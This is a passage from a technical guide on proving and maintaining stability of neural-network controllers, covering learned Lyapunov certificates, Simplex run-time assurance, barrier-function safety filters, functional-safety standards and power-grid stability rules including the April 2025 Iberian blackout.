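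Boffi and colleagues turn the probability into a statement about states by showing that V falls everywhere except near the equilibrium and for some starting states close to the edge of the sampled region. Under their bound, however, halving the radius of the exception around the equilibrium takes 16 times as many runs for a plant with two state variables and 4,096 times as many for one with six. They also have to assume that runs from neighbouring states stay close together, which is already a form of stability. They further assume that the recordings contain the full state, and leave noisy measurements and disturbances to future work.

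The word "certificate" sometimes covers even less. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) fits a Lyapunov function V to a robot's recorded tracking errors and describes the result as certifying input-to-state stability. Shen founded a company that distributes the software. The paper's stated condition is that V rises no faster than some positive constant ε. If V is the squared error, it can grow by ε every second and still meet this condition, while the error grows without limit. The network is trained towards a stricter condition, in which V falls. A reviewer should ask which of the two conditions the recorded runs meet, and for what share of the time.

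A learned V is still useful because a verifier can use it as its first candidate if a model becomes available later. Without a model, the team can at least test V on new runs. If V decreases throughout n runs not used in training, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it fails to do so on less than about 3/n of such runs.

### Retraining and other changes

A verifier checks one set of weights, so its result does not carry over to a retrained network. Suppose the team retrains the balancing device for smoother movement and the network's gain falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The device still balances, but under a constant push of 0.5 degrees it now rests at 1.25 degrees instead of 0.71, so it fails item 1.

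The requirement stays the same for a new controller, and the evidence about the plant still applies if that controller keeps to the states that the recordings cover. The team can first check the new network with the old Lyapunov function, V. If the check passes, the team doesn't need to search for another function. If it fails, the team has to train a new V or change the network.

After a small update, comparing the new controller with the old one may be enough. If a verifier shows that their commands differ by at most 0.01 degrees throughout the region, the team can treat the difference as an additional disturbance. The device still recovers within nine steps in the worst case. Item 3 needs a separate check, because at a lean of 0.01 degrees this difference could cancel the whole correction.

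Other changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Check of V over the whole region, analysis near the equilibrium, closed-loop tests |
| New processor or number format | Delay measurements, rounding bound, comparison of the deployed network with the verified one |
| New sensor, camera or image network | Error bound under all intended conditions; the proof too if the bound grows |
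| New motor, load or operating area | Residual measurements; the proof too if they exceed the assumed bound |
| Bug found in the verifier | Every proof that used the faulty part |

If a controller keeps learning in use, its weights keep changing, so its team would have to verify each update before the controller uses it or rely on a design whose stability does not depend on the weights.

### Joining the proof to other evidence

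An *assurance argument* connects a claim about a system with the evidence for it and explains why the evidence is sufficient. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building such arguments for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The method adapts AMLAS, an existing assurance method for machine learning.

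The method has six stages. The team sets safety requirements for the system and then translates them into requirements for the learned controller. In the third stage, it plans the training, the developers' own tests and the final verification. An independent group writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so that they cannot train the controller to pass. Next, the developers train and test the controller, the independent group verifies it, and then the team tests it as part of the complete system. If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

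The worked example is a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The network reads 48 range measurements and sets the speed of each wheel. The verification group ran random trials and trials that started close to the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle.

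| | Required | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | Random trials (500) | Trials starting near the obstacle (250) | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

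The vehicle met all three requirements except in the trials near the obstacle, where it missed two. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The developers' own tests, which placed objects at random, had not revealed these failures.

The example also contains problems that a reviewer should catch. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages, which can hide missions far above the limit. The printed formulas for the probability model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of its missions. The results suggest that the mistake is in the text and not in the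 calculation, but a verifier given such a formula would check the wrong property.

Imrie and colleagues do not include a stability proof, but the verification stage of AMLAS-RL has a place for one. For the balancing device, the argument would have four parts. Residual measurements support the claim that the real device stays within the model's disturbance bound. The verifier's result, confirmed by a second tool, supports the claim that every loop within this bound meets the requirement. Timing records and file comparisons show that the device runs the network the verifier checked. Tests of the complete device, including shoves at the edge of the permitted region, can reveal problems that the other evidence does not.

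The argument has to remain valid after delivery. Under AMLAS-RL, teams log sequences of faulty behaviour during deployment tests, since a single command rarely explains a failure in a feedback loop. The device can also record its residuals in use. A residual above 0.5 degrees means the proof no longer covers the device's behaviour, even if the device is still upright.

### A reviewer's checklist

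1. Does the formula that the verifier checked express the written requirement, including the starting region, the disturbances and the deadline?
2. Do measured residuals stay within the assumed bound across the whole region and for every permitted load?
3. Does the model include the longest measured delay?
4. Does the proof use the measurements or estimates that the controller really receives, with a tested bound on their errors?
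5. Do the motor limits in the proof match the weakest motor and battery in use?
6. Is the deployed network the one that was verified, and does the proof allow for its arithmetic?
7. Has a second verifier that shares no code with the first confirmed the result, and did both reject a planted error?
8. If the certificate comes from recordings, how did the team choose the starting states, and how often may the certificate fail?
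9. Who decides what to repeat after a change, and who can stop the release until the work is done?

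## Designs that keep the loop stable whatever the network learns

Retraining a network invalidates its stability proof, and some networks are too complicated for any verifier to check. Engineers can avoid both problems by designing the loop to be stable whatever the network's weights are. They can restrict the network's structure so that every setting of the weights gives a stable loop, or leave the network unrestricted and add a simpler, trusted component that overrides it before the loop becomes unstable.

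### Frequency controllers that can only remove energy

The generators on an electricity grid turn in step. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. In *primary frequency control*, power sources respond within seconds, feeding in more power when the frequency is low and less when it is high. The usual rule, called *droop*, makes the change in power proportional to the frequency deviation. An inverter can follow almost any other curve relating power to frequency, so a neural network can learn a better one.

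Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, prove that the loop is stable if this curve, u(ω), is increasing, where ω is the frequency deviation and u(ω) is the amount by which the inverter reduces its power. They also set u(0) = 0, so that the inverter leaves its power unchanged at the correct frequency.

An energy argument for a single generator connected to a large grid explains why this works. Let δ be the angle by which the generator runs ahead of the grid. Then δ changes at the rate ω, and

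M·dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − B·sin δ

Here M is the generator's inertia, p the power driving it, Dω the natural damping and B·sin δ the power that flows into the grid. With δ* as the angle at equilibrium, the energy of the swinging generator is

V = ½Mω² + B(cos δ* − cos δ) − p(δ − δ*)

The first term is kinetic energy, and the other two act like the energy in a stretched spring. Differentiating V and inserting the equation of motion cancels everything except

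dV/dt = −Dω² − ω·u(ω)

If u is increasing and u(0) = 0, then ω and u(ω) always have the same sign. Their product is never negative, so the controller can only remove energy. This holds for every such curve, whatever the network's weights are.

On a whole grid, the frequency may settle at some deviation ω* other than zero. The last term then becomes (ω − ω*)·(u(ω) − u(ω*)). This is nonnegative for every ω* only if u never decreases. The energy also stops falling for an instant whenever ω = ω*, even if the angles have not reached equilibrium. Cui and colleagues add a small extra term to V so that it keeps falling there.

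The proof assumes power lines without losses, steady voltages and ang differences below 90 degrees between connected points. It does not need the values of M, D or B, so the result still holds if the grid's layout changes. However, the paper's region of attraction is too large, because it includes all states with angle differences below 90 degrees, whatever the frequencies. Suppose M = B = 1, p = 0 and there is almost no damping. A generator at δ = 0 with ω = 3 has an energy of 4.5, and swinging to 180 degrees takes only 2, so the generator can swing past that point and fall out of step with the grid. The level set V < 1 is a safe choice, because a generator needs an energy of at least 1 to reach 90 degrees.

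Cui and colleagues build an increasing curve by adding up ReLU neurons that switch on one after another as the deviation grows. The curve consists of straight segments, and the slope of each is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are on. If three neurons switch on at 0, 0.02 and 0.05 Hz with weights 1, 3 and −3.5, the slopes are 1, 4 and 0.5. The training program adjusts the slopes directly and keeps them from becoming negative. With enough segments, such a network can approximate any increasing curve that an inverter is likely to need.

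In simulations of a grid with ten generators, the restricted network had an average cost about 11% lower than the best linear droop. An unrestricted network also appeared to train successfully in runs of only two seconds each, but it destabilised the grid in use. These results show no loss of performance from the restriction, although measuring any loss would require a comparison with the best stable unrestricted controller. The simulated generators were more detailed than those in the proof, so the theorem does not cover their stability, which was shown only in simulation.

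Primary control stops the frequency from falling further but can leave it slightly off its normal value. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses increasing networks to restore the normal frequency, and guarantees stability if the costs at each location meet a further condition. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) trains a similar network for the same task.

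### Voltage control also needs a limit on the slope

The energy argument treats time as continuous. A controller that acts in steps can overshoot, as the cruise control did with a gain above 2. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, study inverters that correct the local voltage by adjusting *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work. At a single location, the voltage deviation follows

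vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − X·u(vₖ)

where X measures how strongly the voltage responds. If u has slope s, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − X·s. The deviation dies out only if s is above 0 and below 2/X, so the curve must rise, but not too steeply.

With several locations, X becomes a matrix because each inverter also affects its neighbours' voltages. The paper proves local stability if the slope at each location i stays between 0 and a cap kᵢ, and the caps satisfy

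diag(k₁, …, k_N) ≺ 2X⁻¹

where diag(k₁, …, k_N) is the matrix with the caps on its diagonal, and the inequality means that the right side minus the left has only positive eigenvalues. One of the paper's examples has two controlled locations with

X = [0.20, −0.16; −0.16, 0.97]

A single cap for both locations can be at most about 2.0. Separate caps can be 7.3 and 1.5, which lets the first inverter respond more than three times as strongly while lowering the second's limit by a quarter. Choosing the caps well therefore lets the networks learn from a wider range of responses. In simulations, the restricted networks outperformed both linear controllers and unrestricted networks.

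This guarantee depends on the grid, because engineers need X to calculate the caps. They can estimate X from smart-meter data but have to recalculate the caps when the grid changes. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes the restriction for controllers that can exchange measurements, by requiring their combined response to be increasing rather than each individual response.

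Imposing a stability condition during training gives a weaker guarantee than building it into the network. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) replaces the network's nonlinear parts with quadratic inequalities and requires the trained weights to satisfy a Lyapunov condition. This allows other network shapes, but the guarantee covers only weights that meet the condition, so the team has to check the weights again after retraining. With either approach, grid connection rules may also restrict the response curve.

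### A robot example with a gap in the guarantee

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues apply the same idea to robot movements learned from demonstrations. They aim for contraction whatever the network's weights are. Their network produces a matrix A(x) whose eigenvalues are all positive, and they calculate the robot's velocity f(x) by integrating −A along a straight line from a reference point to x. With one state variable, the derivative of f is exactly −A(x), so the trajectories always converge.

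With several variables, the derivatives of f generally differ from −A(x), and convergence can fail. For example, if A multiplies both variables by 1 + x₂², integrating from the origin gives the velocity −(1 + x₂²/3)·(x₁, x₂). Near (10, 1), two trajectories separated by a small distance in the direction (1, −1) initially move apart. The method therefore needs an extra condition on A or a separate check of the finished f. Even a valid guarantee covers only the planned motion, which the robot's joint controllers still have to follow.

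### Traffic signals that mix proven rules

A network can also weight rules that already have a guarantee. The traffic-signal controller by Zhu and Tan combines two max-pressure rules. One favours streams with long queues, measured by detectors in the road. The other favours vehicles that have been travelling for a long time, using data from connected cars. At each junction, a network sets the weight of each rule every 15 seconds, but it never selects a green light directly.

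Because the two rules use different units, the controller first rescales their scores so that each rule's best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Suppose the queue rule gives 1 to north–south traffic, 0.33 to east–west traffic and 0 to turning traffic, while the travel-time rule gives them 0.2, 1 and 0. With a weight of 0.25 on travel time, north–south has the highest combined score, 0.80 against 0.50 for east–west. With a weight of 0.75, east–west has the highest, 0.83 against 0.40 for north–south.

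Zhu and Tan prove that the average queue stays finite for any sequence of weights that does not depend on future traffic, so the result holds even for an untrained neural network. Only the queues waiting to enter the road network can grow without limit, and both rules count those in the same way. Mixing the rules can make the chosen signals worse than the best possible ones, but by at most a fixed amount, however long these queues are. The queues' tendency to shrink grows with their length, so it eventually outweighs this loss.

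As with other max-pressure results, demand must leave some spare capacity. The theorem for the travel-time rule also assumes that a stream eventually moves if it gets enough green phases. Operators still need simulations to judge ordinary delays.

In a simulation of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, the learned mixture produced an average delay of 163 seconds, compared with 193 for the queue rule alone, 178 for the travel-time rule alone and 175 for the best fixed mixture. When the controller was used on another city's network without retraining, its average delay was 2.4% higher than that of a controller trained there. Zhu and Tan did not compare their design with a network that selects the signals directly, so the restriction's effect on performance is unknown.

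### The Simplex arrangement

For many plants, no known restriction on the network guarantees stability without making the network useless. *Run-time assurance* leaves the network as it is and checks its commands during operation. The best-known form is the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple backup, a monitor and a switch.

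The balancing device from the earlier sections can serve as an example. Its lean follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, with commands between −1 and 1 and disturbances of up to 0.5 degrees. The backup is the existing controller, which commands −0.9x within the motor's limits and recovers from every lean below 2.5 degrees under any permitted disturbances. A new network, which may send any command between −1 and 1, takes over normal operation. At every step:

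1. The sensor measures the lean x.
2. The network and the backup each compute a command.
3. The monitor calculates the largest lean that the network's command u could lead to, |1.2x + u| + 0.5.
4. If this is below 2.5 degrees, the switch passes on the network's command. Otherwise, it passes on the backup's.

Suppose the device leans 2 degrees and the network commands −0.3. The next lean could be 2.1 + 0.5 = 2.6 degrees, so the monitor rejects the command. The backup commands −1 instead, which keeps the next lean to at most 1.9 degrees. If the monitor had accepted the network's command and switched to the backup at 2.6 degrees, it would have been too late. Under a constant push, the lean would have grown to 2.62 and then 2.64 degrees, even with the motor at full effort.

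The switch therefore has to happen while the plant is still inside the backup's region of attraction, calculated with disturbances included. The team needs to prove only that the backup recovers from this region and that the monitor keeps the plant inside it. For a plant with several state variables, the monitor can use a Lyapunov function V for the backup and accept a command only if V stays below a level ρ in every possible next state. A verifier can establish this level in advance. This is easier than verifying the learned controller because the backup can be a simple formula.

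The network, monitor and switch also need some independence from one another, including separate sensors. If the network crashes or its command arrives late, the switch must pass on the backup's command without waiting.

### Late detection and repeated switching

A simpler monitor compares only the current lean with a threshold T. Its designer must assume that the network will send the worst command when the lean is just below T, which could take the lean to 1.2T + 1 + 0.5. This stays below 2.5 degrees only if T is less than 0.83. The monitor would then take control from the network at many leans where a good command would be harmless.

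If the monitor also responds one step late, no threshold works. The worst command and disturbance could take the device from upright to 1.5 degrees in one step and 3.3 in two, at which point the backup can no longer guarantee recovery. The team can make the monitor faster or limit the commands that the network may send. With a limit of 0.3 degrees per step, for example, a threshold of about half a degree works even with the delay.

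Once the backup has reduced the lean, the switch needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it returns control immediately, a faulty network can increase the lean until the backup takes over again, and the two controllers may alternate indefinitely. The device then stays within its limits but never settles.

On other plants, switching between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable alone, so evidence that both are stable is not enough. Suppose controller A changes the state from (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. If they alternate, starting with A, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and its size doubles at every step.

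Designers often set a stricter limit for returning control to the network than for taking it away, and require a minimum time under the backup. The balancing device could wait until the lean has stayed below 0.75 degrees for ten steps. Limiting the number of returns gives a stronger guarantee, because once no returns are left, the backup stays in control and its own stability proof applies.

The monitor can also enforce stability at every step by accepting the network's command only if V falls enough. On a level floor, the backup reduces V = x² by at least a tenth at every lean of up to 3.87 degrees. If the monitor accepts only network commands that do the same, the lean converges to zero with any network. But this rule would stop a balancing vehicle from leaning forward to accelerate, so it suits only plants that should always return to the same state.

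### Safety filters with barrier functions

A *safety filter* changes the network's command as little as possible rather than handing control to a backup. *SAVER* (2021) uses a model of the grid to adjust a learned reactive-power command just enough to keep the predicted voltages within their limits.

Many filters use a *control barrier function* h(x), which is zero or positive in the permitted states and negative elsewhere. In discrete time, the filter allows only commands for which every possible next state satisfies

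h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(xₖ)

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the state never leaves the permitted set. Among the allowed commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the network's. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is dh/dt ≥ −a·h for some positive constant a.

For the balancing device, the lean x stays within 2 degrees as long as h = 2 − |x| is not negative. With γ = 0.5 and a lean of 1.6 degrees, h is 0.4, so the next value of h must be at least 0.2, which means a lean of at most 1.8 degrees. The disturbance can add up to 0.5 degrees, so the next lean without it, 1.92 + u, must not exceed 1.3. If the network outputs u = −0.2, the filter changes it to −0.62.

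The condition provides safety by keeping the state inside a set, but it does not provide stability because it doesn't require the state to return to an equilibrium. Suppose a faulty network always commands +1. On a level floor, the filter corrects the command so that each positive lean x becomes 0.5 + 0.5x. The lean then approaches 1 degree, which is well within the limit, instead of returning to zero.

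A smaller γ makes the filter more cautious because it lets the state approach the limit only slowly. With γ = 0.25, the filter blocks every command except zero when the device is upright, because the disturbance alone can cause all the change the filter permits. With γ = 1, it allows any command in that position. If the limits are too tight, the device is safe but barely uses its network, and it may behave unlike anything seen in training. The team should test with the filter on and record how often it intervenes.

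The choice of h also needs care. For a drone approaching a wall, the distance d alone is unsuitable because it doesn't account for speed. If the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a better choice is h = d − v²/10, the distance minus the braking distance at speed v. At 10 metres from the wall, h is 3.6 metres if the drone is flying at 8 metres per second and −4.4 metres if it is flying at 12 metres per second. The team must also show that at least one permitted command exists in every state where h is zero or positive. Otherwise, the filter may have no permitted command to issue. Li and colleagues describe how alpha-beta-CROWN can check barrier conditions as well as Lyapunov conditions.

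### How functional-safety standards use the separation

*Functional safety* concerns the parts of a system that must work correctly to prevent harm. The general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four *safety integrity levels* for safety functions, with level 4 the strictest. A system split into a learned controller and a trusted monitor fits this framework because the monitor can serve as the safety function while the network handles normal control. Robot makers use the same separation when they assign stopping and speed limiting to dedicated safety functions.

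The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4 and gives no recommendation for or against it at level 1. This is narrower than the ban on neural networks that people sometimes attribute to the standard. The entry does not cover learned controllers, and a team can still use a technique that is not recommended if it justifies the choice and agrees the reasons with its assessor. Keeping the network outside the safety function avoids the need for this justification, but the team still has to consider how the network can cause danger.

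Under the standard, a team also may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours for a controller that is not part of the safety system. A rarely used safety function at level 2 may fail on at most one demand in 100. This is adequate only if demands are rare. If the network triggers its monitor every day, a monitor that fails once in 100 demands would let through a dangerous event about every 100 days.

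ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence and functional safety. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, AI outside the safety function that can still affect it (for example, by triggering it more often), and AI kept separate enough to have no effect. A learned controller with a monitor usually belongs to the third of these categories. The report separately classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards are sufficient for it, whether additional methods can close the gap, or whether no adequate methods are known. Its suggested designs include supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits and mechanisms that switch away from the AI component.

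A technical report gives guidance but no requirements, so a product cannot conform to one. The same standards bodies are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. All three were still drafts in 2025, so a team that wants to rely on them should first check their current stage in ISO's catalogue and agree with its assessor on which version to use.

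The standards organisation ASTM International has a standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, ASTM F3269. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The design closely resembles Simplex. A safety monitor checks a *complex function*, such as a learned controller, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The strict development requirements apply to the monitor, switch and recovery function, so developers do not have to show that the complex function is correct. However, the recovery function must be shown to work from every state in which the switch may activate it.

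## Power grids and other infrastructure: what operators and regulators require

Grid engineers treat instability as a distinct kind of failure, with its own definitions, limits and tests. Anyone who connects a large generator or battery to a transmission grid must therefore supply evidence about stability, whatever controller the equipment uses. Data-centre cooling has no comparable criteria, and the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence does not provide any.

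### Three ways a grid can become unstable

*Frequency stability* depends on the balance between supply and demand. When supply suddenly falls short, the frequency at first falls at the rate

df/dt = −f₀·ΔP/(2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of the generators' rated power and H is the energy stored in their rotation divided by that rated power, in seconds. On a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, losing 5% of the power makes the frequency fall by 0.31 Hz per second. Without any correction, it would reach 49 Hz in about three seconds, and at that level grids in continental Europe start disconnecting consumers automatically.

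*Voltage stability* depends on reactive power, a surplus of which raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators correct this with generators and *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

*Oscillatory stability* concerns generators and inverters that swing against each other through the lines between them. Near an equilibrium, each swing behaves like e^(−σt)·cos(ωt). Engineers measure how fast it dies out by the *damping ratio*

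ζ = σ/√(σ² + ω²)

If the damping ratio ζ is negative, the swing grows. Each peak is 73% as high as the one before it when ζ = 0.05, and 14% as high when ζ = 0.3.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage. None of the causes the panel lists involves artificial intelligence, but the blackout shows how ordinary controllers and protection devices can together form an unstable loop.

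In the half hour before the blackout, the grid oscillated twice, at about 0.6 and 0.2 Hz. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol and damped the oscillations. Their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Operators had disconnected shunt reactors because voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff, who switch the reactors by hand, had no time to connect the rest.

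At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Spain had lost about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. These generators had also been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and brought other generators closer to the level at which their protection disconnects them. The margin was already small, because Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal.

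By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected. Automatic load shedding started in Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting consumers helps when the frequency is low, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

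Many wind and solar plants in Spain could not counteract the voltage rise because they ran at a *fixed power factor*, a constant ratio of reactive to active power. If such a plant supplies 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars (the unit for reactive power), then halves its output, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. With the increasing response curves described in the previous section, it would instead absorb more as the voltage rises.

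Conventional generators did have to adjust their reactive power, but the Spanish rule only required them to match a reference at least 75% of the time. It set no response time, and missing the target had no economic consequence. Some generators missed even this target. Such a requirement cannot ensure stability, since a generator could meet it for a month and still fail during the 20 seconds when the grid needed it.

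The usual security check did not reveal the danger either. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had shown the system to be "N-1 secure", meaning it could withstand the loss of any single element. But the cascade involved many elements whose protection reacted to the same rising voltage. One inverter company also reported that household-scale units had disconnected. Inverters that run the same neural network could cause a similar mass disconnection, as described earlier.

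ENTSO-E recommends dynamic voltage control by generators, better damping and monitoring of oscillations, protection settings that suit the grid's needs, and defence plans that can handle fast changes in voltage. It considers these remedies technically feasible now.

### What a new power plant has to show

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters. IEEE 2800, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers such plants on transmission grids. It becomes binding only when a grid operator or regulator adopts it. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In 2023, FERC issued Order 901, which instructed NERC to write standards for inverter-based plants on data sharing, model validation,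 planning and operating studies, and performance. Australia's National Electricity Rules include stability criteria for generators.

Some of the criteria require good damping. Others require *ride-through*, meaning the plant stays connected during a disturbance and keeps supporting the grid.

| Rule | Situation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2800 | Plant responds to a step change in voltage or frequency | Damping ratio of at least 0.3 |
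| IEEE 2800 | Low voltage at a solar or battery plant | Ride through for 6 seconds below 90% of normal voltage and 3 seconds below 70% |
| IEEE 2800 | High voltage | Ride through for 1 second above 110%; may disconnect above 120% |
| Australian rules | Oscillation at 0.05 Hz or slower | Damping ratio of at least 0.4 |
| Australian rules | Oscillation between 0.05 and 0.6 Hz | Halves within 5 seconds |
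| Australian rules | Oscillation at 0.6 Hz or faster | Damping ratio of at least 0.1, or 0.05 under the minimum standard |
| NERC PRC-030 | Unexpected change in a plant's power | Owner must investigate changes of at least 20 megawatts and 10% of the plant's rating within 4 seconds |

The same controller can meet one of these limits and fail another. Suppose a solar farm's voltage controller receives a step command and overshoots, with peaks 1, 0.4 and 0.16 kilovolts above the final value, two seconds apart. The oscillation has a frequency of 0.5 Hz and its amplitude halves every 1.5 seconds, so it easily meets the Australian criterion, but its damping ratio is only 0.14, so it fails the IEEE requirement. A developer therefore needs to know which rule applies at the connection point before training a network.

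The owner's evidence usually starts with a computer model of the plant. The grid operator adds this model to its model of the grid and simulates faults, line outages and sudden changes in demand. Some simulations track only the average size and phase of the voltages and currents, so they run fast enough to study a whole country's grid. *Electromagnetic transient* simulations calculate the waveform itself in steps of microseconds. They take much longer but can reveal fast interactions between inverters that the simpler simulations miss.

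The studies must include weak grids, where a small change in a plant's current causes a large change in voltage. A weak grid increases the gain of the loop around the inverter's controller, so a controller that performed well on a strong grid can start to oscillate after a storm disconnects a line.

Engineers then test the finished plant. They make small step changes to its commands, measure the response and compare it with the model's prediction. A draft NERC guideline, listed in *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026), covers a site-specific commissioning plan, inspection of the plant as built, commissioning tests, monitoring, model validation and periodic retests. It also covers complex control architectures and how they fail. In Australia, the owner supplies model data before connection and updates it with measured values after commissioning.

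Many of the American standards are new. By late August 2026, FERC had approved PRC-028 on disturbance recording, PRC-029 on ride-through and PRC-030, as well as standards on verifying models of plants (MOD-026-2) and of the whole system (MOD-033-3). TPL-001-6, which covers planning studies, and a revision of the ride-through standard had passed their final ballots. A project to add electromagnetic transient models to the standards was on hold.

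Large consumers will soon face similar rules. Henry reports that about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the Dominion grid in the eastern United States on 22 July 2026, after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared as expected. Sudden losses of demand can destabilise a grid just as losses of generation can, but they raise the frequency instead of lowering it.

NERC's draft standards for *computational loads* would apply to sites over 50 megawatts that are connected at over 100 kilovolts. Each site's owner would have to describe when the site disconnects and how it recovers, update this description at least every 13 months and take part in studies of the site's effect on the grid. The drafts do not yet set numerical ride-through limits, which a separate proposal would cover.

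### No required proof, and no separate test for neural networks

IEEE 2800, the NERC standards and the Australian rules rely on calculations, simulations and measurements, and do not require a stability proof that covers a whole region of states. The method closest to such a proof is *small-signal analysis*, in which engineers approximate the grid by linear equations around one operating condition and calculate the eigenvalues. Like the similar test for walking gaits, this can prove that the model is stable for small deviations but does not give a region of attraction. For large disturbances such as short circuits, engineers simulate selected cases.

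Simulations may miss a dangerous combination of conditions, but a whole grid has far too many state variables for the verifiers described earlier. A proof for a single inverter over a stated range of grid conditions is more realistic. It could help engineers choose which cases to simulate, but the owner would still have to supply everything the connection rules require.

The same rules mostly specify how a plant must behave at its connection point and have no separate criteria for learned controllers, so a neural network has to pass the same tests as a conventional controller. But three parts of the process are harder for a network.

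The first is the step test. A linear controller has the same damping for small and large steps, but a neural network may respond gently to a 1% change in voltage and violently to a 5% change, or differently to a rise than to a fall. Its developers should therefore test steps of several sizes, in both directions and at several power levels, even where the rules accept fewer.

The model has to contain the network or an approximation that responds in the same way. Manufacturers already supply some inverter controllers as compiled code that the operator can run but not read, and they can include a network's weights in that code. The operator can then simulate the network, but needs the manufacturer's help to use a verifier on it.

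Retraining may count as a change to the plant. American planning authorities define which changes to a plant require a new study, and the Australian rules have a procedure for altering a generator that is already connected. An owner should agree in advance whether new weights count as such a change. If the controller keeps learning in service, the question could arise with every update.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector. It also found no standardised way to test whether AI is safe for the grid in all scenarios, which makes certification difficult. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of these methods partly to the difficulty of explaining their results. Better explanations could help staff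 decide whether to trust a forecast, but they do not show that a controller's errors will die out.

### How grid operators use AI

Grid operators mostly use AI to inform people. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas, uses machine-learning tools to forecast how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power the state's large flexible consumers will use. The short-term forecasts cover two hours in five-minute steps, and others extend a day or a week ahead.

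ERCOT was also developing a program to find errors in electricity market data, because the existing rule-based checks can miss these errors for more than six months. Other uses it is considering include locating the source of oscillations and speeding up the calculations that check whether the grid could survive an equipment failure. Reinforcement learning for frequency and voltage control appears only in a general table of possible industry uses, not in the list of applications ERCOT is considering for itself.

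Other operators describe a similar focus. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, mentions research on using AI for automated decision support in operations and planning. According to Stewart and colleagues, California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports.

Advice is easier to justify than direct control because an operator can reject it. But an operator who accepts every recommendation becomes part of a closed loop. Stewart and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on automation may check it less and lose the skill to take over. A safety case that depends on human review should therefore include measurements of how often staff reject bad advice and how long they take to do so.

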